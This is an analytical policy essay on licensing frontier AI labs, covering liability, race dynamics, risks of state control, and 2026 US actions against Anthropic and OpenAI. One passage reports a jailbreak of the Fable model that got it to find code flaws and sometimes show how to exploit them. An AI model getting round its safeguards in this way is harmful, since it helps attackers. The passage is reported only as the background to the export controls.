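Liability addresses the risks that AI developers impose on others, but not the reward for winning the race. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, September 2026) cites former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan's argument that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable under its existing powers. Greater liability should make labs more careful about fraud, faulty advice and limited cyberattacks, where victims can sue and the company can afford to pay.

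Liability works less well for the largest harms. If an accident did $10 trillion of damage, a company worth $1.75 trillion could pay at most 17.5% of it, and would probably be worth much less by then. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic's prospectus warns that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. In the kind of catastrophe Gan models, no company would be left to sue. A regulator could charge labs for risk in advance, perhaps through a fee that rose with the danger of their work, but it would need the same uncertain risk estimates that a cap on assessed risk requires.

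### The race to the top

Amodei argues that competition can also reward safety, and calls this a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety methods that other companies can adopt, and its responsible practices attract employees rivals also want. Amodei asks recruits who join because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that other companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

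He admits that a company has more influence over its rivals if it is ahead of them, but that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. The strategy therefore gives a safety-minded lab its own reason to race.

Some recent events fit Amodei's account. OpenAI announced its embedded evaluators a month after Anthropic did. But the White House accord had already called for outside auditors, so OpenAI may have been responding to the government. Companies also copy Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic published its perplexity figures within days of OpenAI publishing its own. The story about recruits comes from Amodei himself, and outsiders can't easily check it.

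These practices are also fairly cheap. Evaluators need desks and access, and publishing a method may improve a lab's reputation more than it helps competitors. But by the estimate above, a month's delay could cost a leading lab tens of billions of dollars, and better recruits are unlikely to be worth that much. Anthropic's decision to drop its guarantee on new releases is consistent with competition rewarding safety only up to a certain cost.

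Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own but thinks the rest of its pacing plan has to cover the whole industry. He also reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and says it expects to lose to its rivals without this. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and its 14-day wait before using new models for research is a small example.

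Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambition, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also objects that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, partly by requiring rivals to adopt tests and audits that it already uses. That is a fair reason to have someone other than Anthropic write the standards. The objection also suggests how a license could strengthen the race to the top. If labs expect today's best practice to become next year's requirement, a lab that adopts it early pays for it sooner but doesn't have to rush to comply later, as its rivals do.

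Licensing could also give customers better information. A hospital choosing between two models can compare their prices and try them out, but it can't tell which developer skipped a month of testing. If the regulator published each model's results on the same tests, labs could use safety as a selling point. Hospitals and banks might pay for it, because a model's mistakes would hurt them directly. They have much less reason to pay extra for a lab that is careful about automated research, since carelessness there endangers everyone, whichever model they buy.

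## How a licensing scheme could turn into state control

A regulator that can refuse a license has leverage to ask for favors. Suppose a lab is waiting for approval of a new model when an official calls to ask whether an intelligence agency could have early access. The licensing standards don't require this, and the official never mentions the application, but the lab will probably say yes. Critics of licensing fear that enough requests like this would turn regulation into state control without Congress changing the law.

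The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* warns that once Washington is a company's regulator, customer, military partner and shareholder at the same time, the distinction between public and private decisions "begins to disappear". Applied to licensing, the argument runs as follows:

1. Strong standards need discretion. Nobody can write exact rules for what makes a frontier model safe, so a regulator that can stop dangerous models has to rely on its own judgment.
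2. Discretion over a strategic technology attracts security agencies, which will want a say in how the regulator uses it.
3. Labs that depend on the regulator's approval will comply with requests that go beyond the standards.
4. The government therefore decides what private labs build, release or sell, and to whom.

Several industries have had strict licenses without state control, so the argument fails as a claim about what must happen. It is much stronger as a claim about what is likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three steps had an 80% chance of happening once the ones before it had. State control would then follow about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Halving the chance of any one step would halve that result, so a safeguard can be worth having even if it blocks just one step, and only some of the time.

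### Whether strong standards need discretion

Carpenter (2024) gives several reasons why licensing frontier models the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses drugs could work badly. The product is hard to define, and the possible harms are so uncertain that nobody can put reliable probabilities on them. Under those conditions, an official may refuse a license that an equally competent official might have granted.

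Enforcing compute caps and waiting periods takes less judgment than deciding whether a model is safe. Labs would still argue about what counts as research or as a new model, but those arguments are narrower.

American aviation shows how much the wording of a standard matters. The FAA certifies aircraft against detailed technical rules, and manufacturers still decide which planes to build. From 1938 to 1978, airlines also needed a second kind of license, which let federal officials, for most of that time at the Civil Aeronautics Board, decide which routes each airline could fly and what it could charge. Officials approved a new service only if "public convenience and necessity" required it, which could mean almost anything, and in those 40 years they didn't admit a single new company to the main long-distance market. Adam Thierer recounts in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must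 Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter chose to help fix the board, found it so captured by the airlines that he worked to abolish it.

The airlines stayed private, but a license with a vague test put them under state control by letting the government decide what they sold and to whom. The strict safety license in the same industry did not have this effect.

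### Whether security agencies would get involved

In the 1990s, American companies needed an export license to sell strong encryption abroad, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had a say in who got one. Lotus wanted to offer foreign users of its Notes software a 64-bit key. It won permission in 1996 by designing the international version so that the NSA could recover 24 of the 64 bits, which left the agency only 40 to break. The licensing requirement let a security agency change what a private company built. But after years of lobbying and lawsuits, the government relaxed most of the rules in 2000.

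Security officials also became involved in telecommunications licensing. For years, an informal group from the Justice, Defense and Homeland Security departments, known as Team Telecom, reviewed license applications from companies with foreign owners. It often sought a signed agreement on matters such as who could access the company's equipment. The group had no fixed deadline until a 2020 executive order gave it 120 days for an initial review.

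Congress can limit the role of security agencies. A 2017 defense bill would have let the Pentagon authorize some medical products for troops without going through the FDA. After objections, lawmakers left the decision with the FDA and let the Pentagon request faster reviews.

Frontier AI has more in common with encryption than with drugs. The Cairo Review cites reports that the NSA uses Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and says that Anthropic engineers work inside the agency. Security agencies can therefore take an interest in AI without a licensing law, but such a law would give them regular occasions to make demands. It would also let the government make labs submit models for vetting before release, which the executive branch lacks clear legal authority to do (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball, 2026).

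### Soft nationalization

The Cairo Review's term for early state involvement, "soft nationalization", also refers to a broader forecast about American AI labs. Some people expect a new Manhattan Project, the secret wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, with all frontier research inside one government organization. On the soft nationalization view, the government will instead add controls one at a time as threats appear, and will buy or seize a company only as a last resort. The forecast covers 13 groups of policy levers, each running from mild to severe:

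- Three concern management. The government might start with inspections or a permanent liaison at a lab, and end by choosing its executives or merging its teams into a federal agency.
- Four concern operations: what a lab develops, who its customers are, how they use its models, and how much compute it gets. For development, the levers run from reports to approval of large training runs, then to licenses that labs must renew, and finally to a ban.
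- Four concern security. They include clearances for researchers, secrecy rules for their work, protection against hackers, and a switch that lets an agency turn a model off.
- Two concern money. The government could take shares, from a minority stake to the whole company, or it could tax or cap profits.

The main reason to expect the state to gain control gradually, rather than by nationalizing the labs, is that nationalization would be expensive. Several labs belong to companies worth more than $1 trillion whose other products depend on the labs' models, so separating a lab would damage the rest of the business and lead to years of lawsuits. American politicians also tend to credit competition for the country's lead in AI. And the government can secure access for the military and deny it to China without owning the labs.

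In the scenarios that accompany the forecast, the US government adds each new control in response to an outside event, regardless of whether labs already needed a license. It restricts top researchers' travel after China and Saudi Arabia hire some of them away. It puts government members on the labs' boards after Chinese drone swarms alarm the Pentagon. It buys a startup after the company's vaccine software turns out to be good at designing bioweapons.

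One weakness of the forecast is that the legal and financial obstacles to a takeover, which look large in peacetime, would be less likely to deter a president who thought AI was about to decide a war. Another is that the forecast's term covers everything from a liaison officer to compulsory board seats, so almost any future short of a Manhattan Project would seem to confirm it.

### What could trigger a takeover

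The Cairo Review names four events that could push Washington toward much deeper control or outright seizure:

- A model crosses a recognized danger threshold, especially if its own developer says it is unsafe to release.
- Officials learn about a major training run or a jump in capability too late, or can't evaluate it independently.
- The armed forces come to depend on frontier models for tasks such as cyber operations or targeting.
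- A rival shocks Washington, for example with a Chinese breakthrough.

If a license required labs to report training runs in advance, the government would be much less likely to find out late what they were building, which would remove one reason for a panicked takeover. Licensing would do nothing to prevent military dependence or a Chinese breakthrough. It could make the first trigger, the discovery that a model crosses a threshold, more common, because examiners who test every model will find more that do.

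Even then, The Cairo Review expects the United States to avoid formal ownership for as long as it can, because a takeover would raise questions about compensation, liability, patents and the Constitution that nobody could settle quickly. It says labs are more likely to resemble defense contractors, privately owned but with security clearances, classified projects and a duty to give the government priority in a crisis.

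China's government could seize a lab more easily, but it has less need to because it can already steer companies through procurement, computing supplies, model registration and party channels. A takeover might also drive away the researchers who make a lab valuable. The Cairo Review therefore predicts that even in an emergency, Beijing would begin with tighter licensing and compulsory access. This supports part of the critics' case, because a government that wants control without ownership can use licensing as a convenient way to get it.

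### Whether labs would comply

In 2018 Maria Vullo, who regulated banks and insurers in New York, allegedly told executives at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups such as the National Rifle Association. Lloyd's soon cut its ties with the association. The Supreme Court didn't rule on the case until 2024, when it held unanimously that such pressure, if it happened as alleged, violated the First Amendment. Apple, by contrast, didn't need the FBI's permission to sell phones, and in 2016 it refused to write software that would help the agency unlock a terrorist's iPhone.

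A month's delay that hits only one of three evenly matched labs could cost it nearly $44 billion, according to an estimate from Gan's model. If an official asks that lab for a favor that would cost it $1 billion, agreeing makes financial sense if the lab sees more than about a 2.3% chance that refusing would lead to such a delay, so the official doesn't have to threaten anything.

If the same delay applied to all three labs, none would lose its place, and each would lose only about $4.4 billion from getting its money a month later. An official who can delay a single lab therefore has about ten times as much leverage as one who has to delay all three. Racing increases this leverage because a lab that fears falling behind will give up more to avoid a delay.

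Some labs will still refuse government requests. Anthropic turned down Pentagon demands to change its product, and the government labeled it a "supply-chain risk", as the Cato Institute (2026) recounts. A single favor, such as giving an agency early access, also isn't state control, because the lab still chooses what to build. The government takes over that choice only if its requests become frequent or start to concern the model's design.

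### Thierer's case against political control

Thierer's objections go beyond how a license might change over time. He thinks political control of AI would do harm in four ways:

- Officials would choose which companies and designs to support, although some of today's leading labs were unknown a few years ago and no official would have picked them.
- Companies would put their effort into pleasing politicians and then use their protected position to keep rivals out.
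- The United States would give up the private competition that put it ahead and copy the centralized approach of its authoritarian rivals.
- Politicians would gain influence over what AI systems tell people.

Officials have recently used licenses and a government stake to pressure private companies. Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, threatened broadcasters' licenses over their coverage of the Iran war and over jokes about President Trump. The administration also used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

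The steel example is about a shareholder's power, and most of the R Street Institute article attacks government ownership and profit-sharing. Thierer offers "generally applicable regulations" as a better option. But he also lists licensing among the things that would stifle AI, and Carr's threats are close to what critics of AI licensing fear. Broadcasters need a license, the legal test is the "public interest", and the threat can work even if the agency never carries it out.

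His argument about innovation is less useful here, because people who want to slow a dangerous race see slower progress as a benefit. His argument about speech doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is. A regulator that may judge whether a model serves the public can easily find an excuse to object to its politics, which is much harder if the regulator may judge only whether the model helps people build weapons.

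### Licensed industries and state takeovers

| Industry | What officials judged | The government's other roles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft safety | Whether a design met detailed technical rules | Buyer of military aircraft | Private companies choose what to build |
| Drugs | Whether a drug was safe and worked for a stated use | Buyer through health programs | Private companies choose what to develop |
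| Banking in normal times | Capital, management and risk | Insurer of deposits | Private ownership, with close supervision |
| Airline routes and fares, 1938–78 | Whether the public needed the service | Payer of subsidies | Private ownership, state control |
| Nuclear power, 1946–54 | Nothing, since companies couldn't own reactors | Inventor, weapons maker and owner of the fuel | State ownership |
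| Banks in crises | Whether the bank could survive | Rescuer | State ownership, often temporary |

Nuclear power moved from state control toward licensed private ownership, the opposite of what the critics predict for AI. The government developed the technology as a weapon and owned the fuel before any company wanted to build a reactor. A 1954 law let companies own reactors under license, and a 1964 law let them own the fuel.

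The government took over banks because they ran out of money. Depositors lost confidence in Continental Illinois, one of the ten largest American banks, in 1984. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation took about 80% of the company, replaced its top managers, and had sold its entire stake by 1991. Some rescues last much longer. The government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008 and still controlled them in 2025.

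The state took ownership when it had another role, as a weapons maker or a rescuer, that gave it a reason to own the business. It took control without ownership in the airline industry, where the license allowed officials to decide what the public needed. The strictness of the license doesn't explain these differences, since the FDA is stricter than most regulators and drug companies remain private.

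Unlike early nuclear power, frontier AI was built by private companies. It looks less reassuring in other ways, because the military is already a customer, nobody has agreed on precise safety standards, and there are only a few labs. The labs have also promised large sums to suppliers, about $900 billion in Anthropic's case. If a lab couldn't pay and its suppliers were in danger of failing with it, the government might rescue the lab in exchange for shares. That seems a more likely route to state ownership than a series of license decisions.

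### Limiting officials' discretion

Published criteria are the most direct answer to the claim that strong standards need discretion. In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, Ball describes how the law restrains the FDA. Congress has listed the grounds on which the agency may refuse a drug. The agency must explain in detail and in writing what is wrong with the drug, and the company can appeal, first within the agency and then in court. Ball doesn't want an FDA for AI, but thinks procedures like these protect private companies from politicians' impulses.

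A licensing law should also set criteria for who gets early access to new models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical administration that secretly lets the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election but refuses the Democratic National Committee. Officials would find this much harder to hide if the law defined who qualified and required a public list of those given access.

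A lab can more easily refuse an official's request that goes beyond the licensing standards if the regulator must give written reasons for its decisions and courts can review them. An official who wants to punish the lab for refusing must then invent a reason that will survive in court. In December 2011, the FDA was ready to allow the emergency contraceptive Plan B One-Step to be sold without a prescription or an age limit. The health secretary overruled the agency, and its commissioner said publicly that the evidence supported approval. With that statement on record, a federal judge found in April 2013 that the secretary's decision was politically motivated, and the FDA approved the sales in June. The safeguards worked, but they took 18 months, and any AI lab's lead is unlikely to last that long.

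A deadline for licensing decisions limits the harm an official can do by delaying an application. With a 30-day limit, a lab that refuses to do an official a favor risks losing a month rather than a year. The law also has to specify what happens if the regulator misses the deadline. Automatic refusal would leave labs unprotected, while automatic approval would let dangerous models through when the regulator is short of staff.

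### Treating every lab alike

As the AI Futures Project argues, officials would find it harder to use a uniform compute limit against one company than to use a risk judgment that way. A license based mainly on compute caps and fixed waiting periods would therefore be safer in this respect than one based on officials' opinions of each model.

Even with compute caps, the regulator will sometimes have to judge a particular model. If tests show that one lab's model helps people make a virus, the regulator has to stop that model and leave the others alone. But the law could keep such decisions rare and require more evidence for them. Officials would then have fewer chances to trade an approval for a favor.

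### Independence and expiry dates

Congress used to protect regulatory agencies from the White House by letting presidents fire their commissioners only for a good reason. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress may not restrict the president's power to remove the heads of such agencies. The majority reasoned that the Federal Trade Commission exercises executive power and "must therefore be controlled by the Chief Executive", as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). The decision overturned a 91-year-old precedent, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

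The Supreme Court's ruling on removal lets presidents fire the heads of most independent regulators, though the Court upheld the Federal Reserve's independence on the same day, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). The ruling would probably also apply to a new AI agency, so a president could fire an agency head who refused to put pressure on a lab. Proposals that rely on an independent commission to keep security agencies out are therefore much weaker than they were before the June ruling.

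Judges still have life tenure, and private verifiers don't work for the president. Ball would have elected politicians decide how much risk the country should accept, and leave technical questions, such as how serious a particular flaw is, to the verifiers. The president could still fire the officials who license the verifiers, but would have a harder time changing the verifiers' findings.

Expiry dates work against the gradual build-up of powers. After the September 11 attacks, Congress gave investigators broad access to business records under section 215 of the Patriot Act, originally until the end of 2005. It renewed the power several times, narrowed it in 2015 after Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and let it lapse in March 2020. The power outlasted its original expiry date by more than 14 years, but each deadline forced lawmakers to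 vote.

### Closing the other routes

These protections do little if officials can bypass them. Londoño (2026) argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits. In June 2026, when the United States had no licensing law, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, as Transformer describes in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

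If a licensing law left such powers untouched, officials would have two ways to stop a model and could choose the one with fewer rules. The Center for American Progress would therefore require disclosure and court review for any restriction on a model, "regardless of the authority used", and perhaps let Congress override the restriction. This may be the most important safeguard, because without it officials could still use those other powers to stop a model after a lab had won its case under the licensing law.

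American labs already need the government's goodwill, whereas critics of licensing assume that without it labs could release what they like. Londoño (2026) opposes FDA-style approval for AI but considers this informal system worse. A license with firm limits on officials could give the state less control than it has now.

### Companies stronger than their regulator

Some people worry about the opposite, that companies this rich would control the officials who license them. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in as much money in about a week as FINRA budgets for a year. Ball notes that even without corruption, regulators of complex technologies find it hard not to defer to the companies' expertise. The government also uses the labs' products, so a regulator might hesitate to suspend a model that the NSA relied on.

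Other industries could try to use the regulator too. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies stand to lose business to AI, and Ball warns that a single agency would give them one place to lobby. They might ask for a rule requiring a licensed professional to review any AI work that competes with theirs. Under such a rule, the government would be restricting what labs sell for reasons unrelated to safety or national security.

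Rules that protect companies from officials also help them resist legitimate decisions. A lab that can demand written reasons and sue over them can contest every refusal, and a small agency may start approving whatever a rich lab is willing to fight for. Letting outsiders challenge approvals would reduce this bias, though companies could use the same right to delay their rivals.

A government can control an industry and still depend on it. The Pentagon tells defense contractors what to build, but mergers have reduced its main aerospace and defense suppliers from 51 in the 1990s to five. Because it can't replace these companies, it can't easily punish them. If frontier labs become like defense contractors, the government could direct how a lab's models serve the military but be unable to revoke the lab's license over unsafe research.

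## US government control of AI releases in 2026

The US government relied on Anthropic and punished it in the same year. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Between February and July 2026, federal officials barred Anthropic from defense work, forced two of its models off the market, and got OpenAI to hold back a model. Congress had passed no AI licensing law, so officials used military purchasing and export laws against Anthropic and asked OpenAI to hold its model back voluntarily.

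### The Pentagon's ultimatum

A contract dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Department of War told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that the department had cleared the company for top-secret work while both restrictions were in force.

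On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier on security grounds. He also warned he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

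After Anthropic refused, Trump ordered every federal agency on February 27 to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Formal designations under two procurement laws followed in early March. The department made its written case in a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael cited the refusal, Anthropic's ability to change Claude's guardrails and weights, and an executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. He took the questions as a sign that the company might make its software stop working.

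Anthropic challenged both designations in March. On August 27, a federal judge in California ruled that one designation violated the law behind it, and that officials had punished the company for criticizing them, without first giving it a chance to respond. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1, so the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to do so.

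Any customer may decline to buy, and the California judge agreed that the department could choose its own supplier. But Hegseth also tried to cut Anthropic off from unrelated business with other companies. His other threat was to compel the company to supply Claude on the government's terms, which would have been direction, two degrees of control beyond a license.

### A voluntary review

In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities, and the White House began planning how to review such models before release. Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The draft gave the government 90 days of access, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14 (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence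 Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The final order allows 30 days.

Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on June 2. Under it, the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and may help officials choose those partners. Classified tests are harder to game than public ones, but they are also harder for developers to prepare for.

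The review is voluntary. Section 3 denies agencies any new authority to require licenses, but section 5 preserves their existing legal powers and gives companies no right to sue over how officials carry out the order. Agencies had 60 days to work out the details, but the Commerce Department used one of its existing powers after ten days.

### Fable and Mythos disappear

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring an export license before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic couldn't separate American from foreign users at the scale required, so it switched both models off for everyone.

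Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. According to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), an Amazon researcher found it and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It described the jailbreak as little more than asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also do. But according to the law firm Steptoe, in one case the model also showed how someone could exploit a flaw, which makes the government's worry easier to understand.

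Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs a license to export something. He cited a rule on military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that he stretched both. The rule covers a defined set of countries, but Lutnick restricted every foreign national. Export law controls the release of technology, and someone who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or code. Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could answer that foreign labs copy models by asking them many questions and training on the replies. The essay compares this to working out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer. That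 is also possible, but the rules don't treat it as a release.

No court settled the matter in time. Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, while Anthropic complied and negotiated. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual court review, so challengers are mostly limited to arguing that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers.

On June 26 Lutnick let listed American companies and agencies use Mythos again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that he withdrew the controls on both models four days later, citing his department's new assessment of the risk. Fable became available to the public again on July 1, after 19 days, with a new safety filter that the Commerce Department's AI testers had checked.

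### OpenAI waits

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. That week the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office asked the company to release it first to a small group of partners the government had approved. Lutnick also told Altman he wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

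OpenAI agreed, and about 20 organizations got access. The government didn't publish the list, and other customers had no way to apply. OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending against cyberattacks. CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions.

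OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 13 days later than planned. *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026) reported that Altman said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with the US government but didn't explain them. Nobody outside the talks can tell whether the changes were about safety. If they made the model safer, other labs could learn from them, and if they had nothing to do with safety, the public should know.

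Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) that a White House official denied the administration had given OpenAI approval, saying "no such permission is required or granted". This was legally correct because the government had only made a request, which also meant that OpenAI had no decision to appeal.

### The October task force

On October 4 Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Reuters attributed the year-end deadline for hiring auditors under the White House accord to the task force.

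The accord is only a pledge, but Trump gave the job to the head of the intelligence agencies rather than to an official responsible for consumer safety or technical standards. The NSA had already gained the power in June to decide which models count as dangerous. Critics of licensing predict that security agencies will be drawn to any power over AI releases, and in this case the agencies became involved before Congress had created such a power.

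| | Who decided | Standard | Published reasons | Appeal | Degree of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon designations, March | Hegseth | "Supply chain risk" under two laws | Public statements, then a memo in the court record | Yes, with split results | A purchasing ban, after a threat of direction |
| Executive order, June 2 | Trump; the NSA director decides which models it covers | Classified tests of hacking ability | Yes, but not the tests | No enforceable rights | Pledge |
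| Fable and Mythos, June 12 | Lutnick | Export law, with no published test for models | No | Limited court review | Case-by-case approval |
| GPT-5.6, June 25 | White House offices and Lutnick | None published | No | Nothing to appeal | Case-by-case approval |
| Task force, October 4 | Trump | The voluntary accord | Not applicable | Not applicable | Pledge |

### The administration's reasons

Officials defended the June restrictions mainly on security grounds. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that Lutnick wrote to Anthropic about the danger that foreign military intelligence services would use the models. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" from Jassy but on the government's own assessment of the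 risk. A source told Axios that officials intervened in OpenAI's case because GPT-5.6 was about as capable as Mythos and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate.

A senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. By this account, the company was unwilling to deal with the flaw, and officials stopped trusting it. The Pentagon gave a similar reason. By August, its lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, and now argued only that the department couldn't trust Anthropic.

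The security concern was reasonable, and even the administration's critics accept that it could have justified action. Officials also had good reason not to publish a jailbreak before the developer had fixed it, since that would help attackers. But this doesn't explain why they gave no written evidence to Anthropic, the one company that needed the details. Trust is also a poor standard for a license, because a lab can't prove that it deserves trust as easily as it can add a safety filter, especially when it is suing the officials involved.

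Kessler also said that the Commerce Department hadn't consulted the State, Defense and Energy departments, which normally review applications for export licenses, because an "is informed" letter doesn't require consultation. S&P Global (2026) reports that a congressman asked him how the government could make the next lab come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model if they didn't follow the order's process. His answer makes it hard to describe the June 2 review as purely voluntary.

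### De facto licensing and Ball's alternative

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps were de facto licensing without authority from Congress. Officials decided what standards a model had to meet, who could use it early, and when the public could use it. In August the administration reportedly finished the review process that the June order called for, but it didn't publish the result. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to the secrecy and to giving this much power to a president with a history of punishing opponents.

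It also assumes that OpenAI cooperated partly because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. This is plausible, especially after Kessler's testimony, but it can't be the whole explanation, because according to Axios's source, OpenAI was already working with the administration on the launch before Anthropic lost its models.

Ball reached the same conclusion on June 26 in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. He had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House and was about to join OpenAI, so he knew the officials but also had an interest in the outcome. He wrote that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration. CAISI had just lost a new director days after hiring him, and its staff had reportedly been under an order to stop work for much of the spring. Ball predicted that the government would say "no" to every public release until it had a safety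 standard.

That prediction was wrong. Within two weeks officials had let both Fable and GPT-5.6 go ahead. But there was still no public standard, and each company had to find out in private talks what would satisfy officials, which supports his complaint.

Ball would have the federal government require labs to publish safety frameworks, as state laws already do. As in his 2025 plan, licensed private auditors would check whether each lab followed its own framework and how it controlled automated research. The government could require certification or buy only from certified labs, and Ball expects banks and insurers to avoid a lab that lost its certificate. He concedes that the auditors would at first only hold labs to rules the labs had written, but argues that nobody else yet knows how to write better ones and that auditors working inside several labs would soon learn.

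This would give officials something better than trust to rely on. If an auditor had been working at Anthropic in June, the Commerce Department could have asked it whether the company was ignoring a serious flaw. But Ball says little about who should act when someone finds a dangerous flaw in a model already on sale, and an audit of a company's general practices may not give an answer the same evening. A government without a lawful emergency power would be tempted to use export controls again. Published frameworks and audits would therefore work better alongside a power to suspend a model for a short time, subject to review. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider such a power.

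### Whether a statute would have restrained officials

The US government gained discretionary control over AI releases in 2026 without a licensing law, so refusing to pass one doesn't prevent such control. Less than four months after the Pentagon's ultimatum expired, the government was deciding which customers could use the newest models from two leading labs, OpenAI and Anthropic. Both complied within hours or days, although OpenAI disliked the arrangement and Anthropic thought the order against it was unjustified. Officials used these improvised powers readily, which is a reason to doubt that they would use a formal approval power sparingly.

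The June order against Anthropic was a license requirement. Congress had given the Commerce Department broad power to license exports, and Lutnick used that power to take a product away from Americans. This supports the critics' fear that officials will stretch a licensing law to cover whatever worries them, and it is also a reason to write such laws narrowly.

The Pentagon case allows a comparison of narrow and broad wording, because the department labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic won under the narrower definition and lost under the broader one. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with the California judge's conclusions about the law she applied, but found that the other law defined the risk more broadly. Under that law, a supplier can be a risk if it might "manipulate" its product in a way that denies the government some use of it, even if its motives are honest.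 Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that Anthropic's replacement would now have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. The comparison is only rough because different judges heard the two cases and also disagreed about whether officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its views.

Courts were also slow. Anthropic waited more than five months to win in California, longer than most labs' lead over their rivals. In June the government reversed itself before any judge ruled. A statute requiring written reasons on the first day would have helped Anthropic more than one promising a trial, because the company could have started fixing the right problem at once.

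The June restrictions ended within three weeks, which is some evidence against the idea that state control only grows. Officials had reason to back down because they had got the safeguards they wanted, customers were complaining, and, as Ball points out, companies won't build $100 billion data centers to serve only a hundred approved companies. But officials kept the power to impose new restrictions.

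### Effects on the race

The restrictions made Fable unavailable for 19 days and delayed GPT-5.6's public release by 13 days. Ball explains that even delays this short are expensive because a lab earns back much of the cost of a frontier model in the first few months, before competitors catch up.

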